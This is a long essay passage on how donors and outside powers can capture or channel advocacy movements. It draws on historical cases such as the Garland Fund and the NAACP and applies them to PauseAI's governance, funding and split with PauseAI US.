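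In 1924, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only Black director, gave the Fund a list of five things he thought it should support. Publicity against lynching came first, and equal funding for Black schools came last. The Fund's 1929 plan for the NAACP, worth about $300,000, set aside $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The $100,000 plan that the directors approved in 1930 left out that work and paid for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing.

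Francis uses two kinds of evidence to tell capture from a change of mind. The first is the order of events. The NAACP had a settled priority that differed from the Fund's, and its priorities changed after the money arrived. The second is private reluctance. In March 1930 Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, scolded Walter White of the NAACP for delaying the proposal. White answered that if Ernst would say exactly what he wanted, "I will give you what you want", and later sent a draft in which he claimed "no pride of authorship". Francis thinks it is incomplete to explain the change as a strategic choice by the NAACP's leaders to keep their organisation running, because this ignores how little power Black leaders had when they dealt with white donors. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation or donor had given the NAACP $1,000 or more.

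The letters are weaker evidence than the sequence of events. In the passages Francis quotes from that March, White complains that Ernst is being vague and has already received the costs. He does not object to suing over schools or ask the Fund to restore the money for anti-lynching work. His clearest protest came in 1933, after the Depression had shrunk the grant and the Fund's committee had dropped juries and housing. The minutes are also limited evidence, because a board that has just won a large grant for school lawsuits will discuss schools more often, whoever chose the subject.

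#### The NAACP's own reasons

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, argues that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for choosing schools. In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, Witt (2022) points out that W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, asked the Fund in 1924 for money to study unequal Southern schools. Johnson argued that better schools would help Black workers take their place in the labour movement. This was a shrewd argument, because many of the Fund's directors mainly wanted to support unions and complained that the NAACP had no labour programme. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) describes tying the interests of white workers to those of Black communities as a deliberate strategy.

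The NAACP's leaders also believed that the adverts of 1922 had sharply reduced lynching by the middle of the decade. If so, they had a reason unrelated to funding to give other problems more attention. The grant was also small, eventually totalling barely $30,000, or about 3% of the Fund's spending. Yet the NAACP and its legal arm kept up the schools campaign until they won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. The Fund's money can't explain why they persisted for so long, although an early grant can have lasting effects by determining which lawyers a group hires.

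Witt's evidence has its own weakness, because applicants tell donors what they expect donors to like. Du Bois supported the 1930 proposal with a twelve-page memorandum on his magazine's coverage of Black workers, but he had an obvious reason to stress that subject to these directors. In October 1930, after the directors had approved the money, White told A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railway porters, that the grant aimed to put Black labourers on an equal footing with white ones. White may still have been telling Randolph what Randolph wanted to hear. The NAACP's 1924 letter urging the American Federation of Labor to include Black workers in its organising is more convincing, because the federation was not funding the NAACP. The letter shows that the NAACP's interest in labour was real, but not that it would have chosen schools without the grant.

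The two organisations are also hard to separate. Johnson sat on the three-man committee that designed the grant, with Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett. The full board approved it by only 6 votes to 5, with Baldwin, the Fund's dominant figure, opposed. The Fund therefore had no single preference to impose on the NAACP. Witt used to argue that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) he drops both that claim and its reverse, and calls the relationship "mutual remaking".

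The vote was close partly because of a different attempt at capture, by the Communist Party. William Z. Foster, the first Communist on the Fund's board, was known for what the party called "boring from within", which meant joining unions and progressive groups to take them over. Baldwin at first tried to limit the number of Communist directors, but his views moved left and he ended up helping Foster. In 1930 the Communists and their sympathisers opposed the NAACP grant and supported front groups that campaigned for Black self-determination in the South. Other left-wing organisations expelled the party's members, as Brookwood Labor College did in 1932 and the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union did in 1934.

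The evidence supports a modest version of Francis's argument. Equal schools were already on Johnson's list, so the Fund did not give the NAACP a new cause, but its money probably helped to move schools from the bottom of the list to the top. Historians could test the argument on the dozens of other organisations the Fund supported. If Francis is right about the 1929 decision, their agendas should have moved towards the directors' interests more after it than before. She expects capture mostly when a group is young or short of money and has few possible donors. Many groups that campaign on AI fit this description.

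### Money that follows protest

Francis studied one organisation, while Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert asked a similar question about the whole civil rights movement in a 1986 article, which *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises. They compared newspaper reports of protests with records of grants and found that protest rose first and the money followed, so foundations did not manufacture the movement. Their finding contrasts with an earlier argument by the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald that much of the activism of the 1960s came from professional organisers with outside funding.

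Jenkins and Eckert then asked whether the money had changed the movement. Most grants went to moderate organisations, especially from the mid-1960s, and made those organisations more moderate. They call this channelling, and distinguish it from co-optation by looking at what the movement campaigned for. The grants did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant Black Power agenda, and some donors had knowingly supported militants. Funding declined after 1973, when there was less disruption.

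Channelling can change a movement even if every group keeps its opinions. Suppose a moderate group and a militant group each raise $200,000 a year, and a foundation then gives the moderates another $600,000. The moderates' share of the movement's money rises from 50% to 80%, and they can now hire most of the staff and answer most of the journalists' calls. A historian who read the moderates' letters, as Francis read White's, would find no sign of pressure from the foundation. A donor that dominates a field, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety, could have this effect while leaving each grantee free to say what it likes.

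Foundations have sometimes done both. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes how the Ford Foundation preferred established civil rights groups in the late 1960s, which is channelling. But Francis also cites Robert Allen's argument that Ford's money moved the Congress of Racial Equality from Black Power to Black capitalism. Erica Kohl-Arenas, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that foundations repeatedly encouraged the farm workers' movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics.

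Herbert Haines traced the outside income of seven civil rights organisations and found that it grew between the 1950s and 1970, especially for the moderates, while other parts of the movement were becoming more militant. He concluded that the militants had made donors keener to fund moderates. If he is right, the moderates did not have to change their goals to attract the money. But he measured only income, so his figures can't show whether their goals changed afterwards. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, notes that 46% of the data on outside income were estimated or missing. Gaps of that size need not undermine a rise over nearly two decades, but a jump in any single year might just be a bad estimate.

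A group can also become more cautious without any donor asking it to. Suzanne Staggenborg's study of groups that campaigned for abortion rights, which *Organizational Issues* also summarises, found that professional staff tend to introduce formal rules and membership lists. These help a group survive bad conditions but also lead it towards conventional tactics such as lobbying. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), arguing that poor people win concessions by disruption and that building organisations tames them. Later researchers mostly concluded that organisations do tame movements but sometimes help them win.

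By the definitions used here, Staggenborg describes drift and Allen describes funder capture. The two look the same from outside, since in both a militant group hires staff, takes grants and becomes more cautious. Comparing groups that live on members' subscriptions with groups that have foundation grants could distinguish them. If the subscription-funded groups become just as cautious when they hire staff, the staff are the likelier cause, but if only the grant-funded groups do, the likelier cause is the money.

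### Working Families for Wal-Mart

The movement Jenkins and Eckert studied existed before its funders arrived, whereas Wal-Mart tried to create supporters where it had few. At the end of 2005, when unions were attacking its wages and health insurance, the company set up Working Families for Wal-Mart with the public relations firm Edelman. The following autumn, a blog called Wal-Marting Across America followed a couple driving across the country in a motorhome, parking at Wal-Mart stores and meeting contented employees. The couple were real, but Working Families for Wal-Mart paid for the trip, and the blog did not make clear that the money came from the company. Reporters exposed the arrangement that October, and Edelman's chief executive apologised.

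Edward Walker discusses the group in *Grassroots for Hire* as a sponsored campaign that went wrong. He argues that such campaigns work better when the sponsor is open about its role and recruits partners who have their own interest in the issue. Wal-Mart's campaign did badly on both. Shoppers benefited from Wal-Mart's low prices, but few had any reason to spend their evenings defending the company.

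The two conditions solve different problems. If a sponsor is open about its role, no reporter can later expose it, which also protects other groups if Walker and Le's experiments on spillover are right. Support from partners with their own interest in the issue is better evidence of what voters think than calls from a list that the sponsor bought. If a foundation openly helps a nurses' union lobby for safety tests on medical AI, for example, a legislator can see that the nurses were complaining before the foundation arrived and will probably still be complaining after it leaves.

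A campaign can meet one condition and fail the other. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition sought partners with their own interest in children's safety but was not open about OpenAI's role. Build American AI had a public link to Leading the Future but found its supporters through adverts.

Walker's advice fits these failures, but failures are easier to find than successes. A company that hides its sponsorship, wins the vote and is never caught won't appear in anyone's book. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often concealment backfires. They are better evidence of how concealment goes wrong and what an honest sponsor can offer instead.

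### The nuclear freeze and Occupy Wall Street

PauseAI believes a movement needs one clear demand. The nuclear freeze campaign had one. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with ways for each to check on the other. PauseAI's demand for a treaty has the same basic form.

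The freeze spread partly because it was simple. Supporters did not have to understand the differences between missiles, and because both countries would stop together, they did not have to favour disarming first. Town meetings across Vermont endorsed the freeze in March 1982. In June perhaps a million people rallied in New York for disarmament, and in November voters in eight states approved freeze proposals.

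The nuclear freeze campaign could not control what politicians did with its demand. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in 1982. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding version that amendments had weakened. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a real freeze would have stopped. Dozens of members voted for both. In 1984 leading Democratic candidates for president supported the freeze and many activists worked on the elections, but President Reagan easily won re-election. The campaign then declined, and in 1987 it merged with SANE, an older peace group.

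The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians softened the nuclear freeze as they adopted it. The campaigners had wanted politicians to adopt it, so this was not a hostile takeover, and the demand stayed the same, at least in name. A single simple demand kept the coalition together, but it also let legislators take credit for a vote without risking anything. Leicht has a similar fear about movements that support "AI safety" in general, and the freeze suggests that a more definite slogan does not remove the danger.

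The freeze campaign may still have achieved something. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union from 1984, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish an entire class of missiles, which a freeze would have left in place. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between those dates.

Occupy Wall Street, by contrast, never agreed on a single demand, although Adbusters, the Canadian magazine that called for the protest in 2011, had asked people to bring one. The protesters camped in Zuccotti Park in New York from 17 September and made decisions in open assemblies that aimed for consensus. At the end of the month they published a list of grievances against corporations, with a note that it was incomplete. Some protesters thought that making demands would recognise the authority of a political system they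 rejected. Others feared that any list of demands would drive people away.

Some incoherence may help a movement. According to *Organizational Issues*, the anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine held that movements benefit from being loose networks with many leaders. In their view, opponents can't co-opt such a movement by winning over one person. Its different groups can also attract different people and ask for different concessions, even inconsistent ones, which keeps opponents off guard.

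No party could absorb Occupy by granting a single demand, but nobody could negotiate for it either, and sympathetic legislators had no Occupy bill to introduce. By the time police cleared the park in November, "We are the 99 percent" had become a common slogan and newspapers were writing much more about economic inequality. A movement that wants people to notice a problem could reasonably copy Occupy, but one that wants a treaty with inspections can't, because somebody eventually has to say what inspectors should look for.

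The two campaigns differed in much more than their number of demands. The freeze campaign wanted two governments to stop a specific policy, while Occupy objected to how a whole economy worked. Occupy might have had just as little effect on legislation with a single demand, and the freeze campaign might have had the same result in Congress with five.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Scholars write about the NAACP, the freeze and Occupy because they are famous, but fame is a poor basis for choosing evidence. The Garland Fund's schools grant attracts attention because it led to *Brown*. Witt mentions that the fund also gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that closed within months, but few people now care whether that grant changed the paper's politics. Famous cases can show that capture or absorption happens and how it works, but not how often. Writers can also choose the case that suits their argument,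 or end the story at a convenient point, as the dispute over Leicht's Brexit comparison illustrates.

The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he drew a random sample of American groups, including obscure ones, that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945, and ended up with 53. He examined whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained anything new. He counted a group as co-opted if it won acceptance but its people gained nothing, and used the term pre-emption for cases where they gained something but the group never won acceptance.

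This is a useful way to judge compromise because it depends on what members got rather than what leaders intended. By this standard, the freeze campaign looks co-opted after the House vote of 1983, since Congress endorsed its language but still funded the missile. Occupy looks more like a case of pre-emption, if its supporters gained anything.

Gamson found that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, and that groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power almost always failed. Groups that want to overthrow their opponents often want many other changes too, so single-issue groups may have done better because their demands were more modest rather than because they had only one.

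Gamson published his data, and others reanalysed them. Jack Goldstone argued in 1980 that a group's organisation and tactics did not explain its success, after accounting for groups that wanted to displace their opponents. In his view, the occurrence of a national crisis, such as a war or a depression, mattered more. Gamson disputed this. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof found that not trying to displace opponents and avoiding internal factions mattered most. If they are right, having a single demand may help a movement mainly by giving its members less to split over, and a group could get the same benefit from a good way of settling disagreements.

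A sample of 53 groups is too small to settle much. If half of them had one demand and half had several, their success rates would have to differ by about 27 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The sample also ends in 1945, before television and before foundations paid for much activism. Neither of Gamson's findings fits a pause well. A pause is a single issue, but it would stop AI companies from doing the work that they and their investors value most, so they might resist it as fiercely as if a movement were trying to replace them.

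## Keeping money and control from taking over a group

Megan Ming Francis expects donors to capture a group most easily when it is young or poor and has few people to ask for money. PauseAI was in that position in June 2026, when Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes appealed for funding from the AI safety community in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026). Their appeal describes the group's structure and finances in unusual detail, and readers dispute parts of it in the comments.

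### How PauseAI's federation works

PauseAI began in 2023 as a chat server that its founder, Joep Meindertsma, set up for volunteers. It later had a leadership team of about twenty people, and different members turned up to each meeting. Fournes, who had led the French chapter, became chief executive in December 2025, and a small paid team now makes the decisions.

The Federation Charter (PauseAI Global, 2026), dated 26 March, sets out how people can organise under the PauseAI name. Anyone who wants to start a local group needs approval from the head of the country's chapter or from PauseAI's organising director. The group gets resources and a place on the website only after that approval. Local groups can be quite informal, while a chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Chapters receive more help and carry more responsibility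 for the movement's reputation.

Every chapter adopts the same founding documents: a mission statement, core values, public positions, guidance on messages and a code of conduct. A chapter can add to these but not contradict them, and it decides almost everything else itself. The French chapter, for example, asked candidates in municipal elections for AI safety pledges and ran its own campaign around a G7 summit, but it could not drop catastrophic risk and campaign only about copyright.

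PauseAI enforces this mainly through a brand licence. If the central organisation revokes a chapter's licence, the chapter loses the right to use the name. PauseAI also wants to own the chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it can take those back too. As of June, it had not finished arranging this, and until it does, a chapter that breaks away may be able to keep its followers.

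Other rules cover day-to-day work. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass press requests to their national chapter, which sends the important ones to the communications director. PauseAI also asks national leaders to share notes of their planning meetings and to talk to the organising director every month. It gives them recruitment targets, such as five sign-ups a month for a chapter with up to 20 active members.

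The federation grows by having organisers train other organisers. In Germany, a full-time volunteer who looks after local groups helps each new leader plan a first event, then travels to the city to hand out leaflets with the people there. The new group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader moves away. This is cheap, but mistakes can build up. If each organiser passed on 90% of what they learned, the fifth generation would receive only about 59% of the original. Shared documents help because new organisers can check them instead of relying on their trainer.

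### Takeover from below and from above

The appeal's table of ways the movement could fail includes capture and drift, in which the movement is "pulled off-mission or co-opted as it grows". The warning signs are chapters or messages that depart from the core values, and entryism, where people join a group to take it over. The listed defences are the charter, the revocable licence, the code of conduct, routing messages through the centre, and approved training material. PauseAI rates this failure as "reversible by design".

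A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated in the comments that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. If those members could vote on PauseAI's demands, they might well change them. He said the Australian chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. But someone who went to the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker there had not mentioned extinction.

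All the defences in that entry protect the centre from its chapters. None would stop a donor who won over the chief executive. The licence would make such a donor more powerful, because whoever controls the centre can discipline more than fifteen national groups. A donor trying to capture a loose network would have to persuade many people separately.

One commenter passed on the related objection that campaigners for a halt to AI are collecting a "blob" of political will, and that more skilful political operators will take control of it. Railway companies arguably took control of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to restrain them but may have ended up suppressing their competitors. AI companies might similarly set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a role in enforcing a treaty, and obtain an exemption for their own "safety research".

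PauseAI replied that a precise demand makes tampering easier to spot, and that its members already distrust the industry. It had less to offer on capture of the leadership, saying that its structure provides some safeguards, that its leaders have shown commitment and integrity, and that it may be able to do more. But safeguards should work even when leaders lack those qualities.

The best evidence for PauseAI's confidence comes from another Australian director. A volunteer had proposed guidelines for ethical investment that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When the director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative from another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned within minutes that companies could exploit it, and gave examples from greenwashing. Chapters need to feel free to raise such objections, and a head office that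 can revoke their licences could discourage them.

#### Who can remove the leaders

PauseAI describes its paid executive team as the decision-making body, and gives Fournes responsibility for strategy, governance and the budget. The executives report to a board that includes Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views through an advisory council. The legal entity is a Dutch foundation, which has no members under Dutch law, and supporters don't appear to have a vote. PauseAI listed three board members in 2024, all unpaid, but it is unclear how the foundation picks new ones.

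This weakens PauseAI's claim to be grassroots but does not defeat it. The people who take part started the group and do most of its work, and Fournes spent two years as an unpaid volunteer. It is doubtful whether they also control it. The appeal says that people who had joined the London march over present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. An attendee replied that nobody at the assembly converged on anything, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. If so, the people who turned up to march were endorsing a demand that the organisers had already chosen.

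PauseAI could give chapters more power without letting each one set its own policy. For instance, it could let them elect some of the board and require two-thirds of them to approve any change to the mission. With fifteen chapters, an entryist faction would then need the support of ten to change the mission, and so would a donor who had won over the executive team. This would slow decisions down, which matters to a group that believes it has only a few years.

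### Money until October

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000. Longterm Wiki lists $715,000 raised by the end of 2025, and both figures can be right if PauseAI had not yet spent some of the money. Either sum is small for this field. Fournes pointed out that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, about 28 times PauseAI's three-year budget.

The appeal said that the money would last until October 2026, and set out what three annual budgets would buy:

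- $300,000 would keep the executive team at work and pay for two training conferences a year.
- $1 million would add directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organisers, and money for new chapters, especially in Asia.
- $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers, senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, a proper content team and PauseAI's first paid campaigns.

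The fundraising director's job would be to ensure that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". But growth does not make a group more independent if the new money comes from one donor. Suppose PauseAI raised $300,000 from many small donors and a single foundation added $700,000. The foundation would be supplying 70% of a $1 million budget. If it also paid for the rise to $3.5 million, it would be supplying 91%, and most of the staff would lose their jobs if it stopped giving. If three foundations split the $700,000 equally instead, each would supply less than a quarter of the $1 million budget. That would protect PauseAI only if the three made their funding decisions independently.

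Subscriptions are the usual alternative. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and PauseAI calls it the first chapter to support itself. The model is promising, but PauseAI would need 10,000 members paying $30 a year just to cover its survival budget.

#### After October

Soon after the appeal, Fournes told a reader that PauseAI had just heard of a significant donation, which should keep it going for two more months. At the survival budget, two months cost about $50,000. He said PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if money began to run out.

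PauseAI was still active in the autumn, when Formosa Deportiva reported the surge in volunteers after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Its British chapter had also been short of money. According to a quotation a reader posted under *One year of PauseAI UK*, the central organisation could fund the chapter only until the end of June 2026, and in a separate appeal PauseAI UK said it had about three months' money left. Yet *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing* (Shapira, 2026) advertised the chapter's march in London for 21 November. The extra donation would have funded the central organisation until about December, and it is unclear how much it has raised since.

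Dates like these don't reliably predict when a group will close. Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, said that PauseAI US had full funding only until the end of that year, and it is still operating. An appeal with a deadline also raises more money than one without. But short funding horizons harm a group even when it survives. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that underfunded groups develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they could achieve a lot. Vael Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and so naturally sympathizes with them.

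Donors do have money for other kinds of work. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* announced that Coefficient Giving was offering new organisations up to $20 million each in seed funding, mainly for technical AI safety. That maximum is nearly six times the largest annual budget PauseAI had proposed. PauseAI did not choose to depend on a few grants as a way of protecting its independence.

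### The missing American group

According to a note in the appeal, it was about PauseAI and not PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Dave Kasten, the Washington policy strategist, objected that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what its American counterpart did. He thought the history was incomplete without explaining how the two had developed together, and he recommended that a group asking for money be more candid.

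Kasten was not neutral, because Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, had repeatedly attacked him on X for mixing with employees of AI companies. He had asked both organisations to stand up against the attacks. But PauseAI's own website supports part of his complaint. In early 2026 it still listed Elmore among the leaders of PauseAI's national chapters and called PauseAI US one of the national organisations in its network. The note was right that PauseAI US is legally separate, as a Californian nonprofit of its own, but it left out this connection, which a donor would probably have wanted to know about.

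A PauseAI staff member first replied that there had been a lot to cover and that PauseAI planned to say more. Kasten said this read as if PauseAI were managing him. The staff member then explained that the shared history was not central to an already very long post, and that including it would have blurred the distinction between the two groups. She promised a fuller reply within days, but later said she would leave the matter to Fournes, who knew the history better and was on leave.

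By early September PauseAI had emailed supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, giving Elmore's attacks on people's character as a main reason. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records a long argument over whether this was fair. One volunteer called it "a really confusing situation for volunteers and newcomers". Astral Codex Ten took PauseAI's side but gave Americans three options: ask PauseAI how its expansion into the United States was going, join PauseAI US despite its flaws, or join a smaller group called StopTheRace.

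The split shows a limit to the brand licence. PauseAI could withdraw its endorsement, but PauseAI US carried on under the same name. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that in PauseAI's place he would probably change his organisation's name to get away from the association. A licence restrains groups that have accepted it or depend on the central organisation for something, but PauseAI US had its own corporation, donors and volunteers, in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

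Expelling members has a similar limit. It enforces a group's own rules but doesn't keep those members out of the wider movement. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore said she had "kicked out" two members of PauseAI US who wanted to break the law in protests. They went on to found Stop AI.

#### Did funders cause the break?

Some readers suspected that PauseAI's decision was motivated by money. One commenter said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support PauseAI because the fund had ruled out all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI anxious about upsetting large funders, and that those funders were angry in substantial part because of PauseAI US. If PauseAI disowned an ally to please donors, that would be funder capture.

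The suspicion that funders influenced PauseAI's break with PauseAI US is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Francis used two kinds of evidence in the NAACP case, the order of events and private reluctance. The order of events fits here, since PauseAI announced in June that it was running out of money and broke with PauseAI US by early September. But it fits equally well if PauseAI was reacting to Elmore's posts, which had been putting people off for months. At least one person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI approved of the posts, and a group that depends on volunteers would want to deal with that whatever its donors thought. Evidence of private reluctance would have to come from messages between PauseAI and its funders, and nobody has published any. PauseAI also kept its demand, which counts against the suspicion.

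PauseAI US has the opposite arrangement. Elmore has said that her posts on X represent the worldview her organisation wants to express, so the founder's views and the group's are nearly the same. A funder who wanted PauseAI US to be kinder to AI companies would have to change her mind, and she has shown that she will lose allies over the question. One reader was drawn to PauseAI US partly because its position on working for Anthropic made it unlikely to receive large amounts of Anthropic money. A stubborn founder can protect a group against donors quite well, but not against her own mistakes, and it isn't clear that ordinary supporters could do anything about those.

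### PauseAI US, ControlAI, Encode and Humans First

Five facts would help an outsider judge how independent a campaign group is: who its donors are, how much the largest one gives, whether members pay dues, who chooses the leaders, and whether AI companies contribute. Public information on these four groups is incomplete. A group's accounts or bylaws may fill the gaps described below, so the gaps are not evidence that anyone is hiding something. American charities have to publish tax returns that show their income and directors, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names, so an outsider often has to find a grant in the donor's return instead.

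PauseAI US's known donors are individuals and grant-makers. Encode publishes a list of its funders. Humans First has acknowledged its loan from the Center for AI Safety, but not the amount. ControlAI's donors are less clear. Fournes says ControlAI's operating budget is about ten times PauseAI's.

The share of a group's income that comes from its largest donor matters more than who the donors are, and that share is unclear for all four groups. Manifold for Charity's $100,000 to PauseAI US in 2024 might have been most of that year's income or a modest part of it. None of the four is known to rely on members' dues. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, the group argued that small gifts were particularly useful to it because many charitable funders exclude political organisations. Much like dues, small gifts from many people make a group less dependent on any one donor, but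 they give the donors no formal say.

Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, which recruits volunteer leaders for its local groups through applications. Staff of the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First and then looked for people to lead it. In both cases the leaders came before most of the members. It is unclear how ControlAI and Encode choose their leaders, but this matters less because both mainly work on legislation and briefings, and a group that lobbies with arguments doesn't need its supporters to elect anyone. A group has more need to explain how it chose its leaders if it tells a senator that it speaks for thousands of her constituents.

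It is also unclear whether AI companies fund any of the four. Even if the companies give nothing, their employees can give as individuals. Pull the Plug's organisers told a newspaper that their backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, and the newspaper reported that tech insiders fund several such campaigns. There could soon be many more of these donors. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected staff at the leading laboratories to become very rich when their companies went public, and warned that if their money flowed "too narrowly and visibly" it would raise suspicion and rouse opponents.

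### What anonymous donors cost

Naming every donor is the obvious remedy, but it gives accusers material, and a group that does it has to expect hostile articles drawn from its own website. The Stanford Review could connect Encode to effective altruism because Encode had published its funders, and much of Politico's article on congressional fellows also came from public pages. In the Gates Foundation experiment, readers who knew about the foundation's role became more suspicious once somebody attacked the bill.

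PauseAI UK has compromised on donor transparency. Its director, Joseph Miller, would prefer to publish all its donations, but says that much of the money on offer comes only if the donor isn't publicly named. Some donors work at AI companies and fear retaliation. Others support political candidates whom industry super PACs might target if the link became public, or fund think tanks that don't want to be associated with protesters.

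The chapter therefore checks who its donors are, even when the public isn't told. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must provide a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the chapter checks whether they are under sanctions or notorious. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. For example, someone who had invested heavily in one AI company might want PauseAI to protest only against its rivals. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. If a donor with major financial interests in AI tries to influence strategy, the chapter is supposed to return the money. It applies similar checks to advisers who steer other people's donations, which is sensible because three foundations with the same adviser may really be making one decision.

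These are better rules than many campaign groups have, but outsiders can't see whether anyone follows them. Miller, who needs the money to pay his staff, is one of the board's four members. PauseAI UK says the board represents the people the chapter speaks for, and apart from Miller none of its members has ever taken pay from PauseAI. But they are all long-standing supporters, and the chapter doesn't say that supporters elected them. Miller admits that the rules leave other problems too. PauseAI wants to show its cause is respectable, and it is a little embarrassing if its own donors won't support it in public.

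The group could tell the public much more without naming anybody. It could publish the number of donors above £10,000, the share of income that came from the largest, how many of those donors work for AI companies, and whether any gift came with conditions. An outside accountant could confirm the figures. Even without names, a legislator would worry much less if the largest donor was a hospital worker who gave 15% of the income than if it was an AI laboratory employee who gave 80%.

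Figures of this kind won't satisfy everyone. In a small field, people may guess who the 80% donor is, and an opponent can quote the percentage as easily as a name. But a group with a bad figure already has a problem, and publishing the figure gives it a reason to look for other donors. Campaigners who publish nothing about their funding will keep facing the complaint that Transformer made about Public First Action. Full names matter most when a group spends money on elections, because voters need to know who is trying to influence their choice. For a volunteer group that hands out leaflets at a Tube station, publishing the shares and the conditions would answer most of a sceptic's reasonable questions.

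## Choosing demands, allies and limits on tactics

A group that controls its own money and leadership can still demand something useless or ally with people who have different goals. AI safety groups have made very different choices about demands and allies, and each choice addresses some of Leicht's objections better than others.

### Four ways to build support

PauseAI gives all its supporters one demand, a pause under a binding treaty. PauseAI US does much the same, and welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept that solution. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* cites polls that partly support him. In one, 64% of Americans thought developers should either prove superhuman AI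 safe and controllable before building it or never build it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of Britons backed a global treaty to ban AI more intelligent than humans. But people can easily tell a pollster that something dangerous should wait, and these figures don't show how many would accept slower economic growth in return.

A single demand helps because members don't have to agree about why they want it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate campaigners argue about nearly everything but stay together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She wasn't sure that people worried about AI could ever agree on one goal, and suggested that their groups meet regularly to look for one. PauseAI is in effect offering its own demand as that goal.

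Leicht instead recommends a collection of narrow groups, each speaking for a constituency it can credibly claim to represent. His model is Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with campaigns for laws against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Copyright campaigners can't capture a musicians' group that already campaigns on copyright, and a scandal at one group need not damage the others. But Encode's focus didn't stop OpenAI, in its subpoena, or the Stanford Review, in its article, from later treating it as part of an effective altruist network. Leicht's plan also leaves experts to deal with the largest risk, because musicians who win royalties have no further reason, as musicians, to ask for limits on training.

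The Future of Life Institute has tried the opposite approach with its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which gathers union, religious and political figures behind general principles, such as keeping humans in charge of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a similarly wide base, on the grounds that existential risk comes last among the public's worries and may need other causes to get onto the agenda at all. Alex McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres have one cause, a set of unaccountable investors and executives who are concentrating power.

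People who agree on that diagnosis could still want different policies. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power more widely, but the smaller companies might race just as hard. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm a broad alliance. As an example of a factual dispute between the two sides, he cites the water use of data centres. The declaration postpones such arguments, because they usually start when somebody turns a principle into a bill.

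PauseAI has also tried to recruit people through a present harm. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. In France the campaign produced a survey that Le Monde relayed, simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, more than seventy testimonies and an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers. Recruits can see from the campaign's name that PauseAI has another worry, which largely answers Andrew Ng's complaint about campaigners who adopt whatever issue persuades people. It is less clear whether the method works. PauseAI has counted emails and testimonies, but it would need to follow up with those people months later to find out how many had asked a politician for a pause.

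### Five tests of a demand

Whichever way a group recruits, it eventually has to name something it wants done. Five tests help to judge whether a demand is coherent.

1. Some person or institution has the power to grant it.
2. Members can see whether they are getting closer to it.
3. It still makes sense after the technology changes.
4. It follows from the reasons members joined.
5. It would reduce the risk that the group says it exists to reduce.

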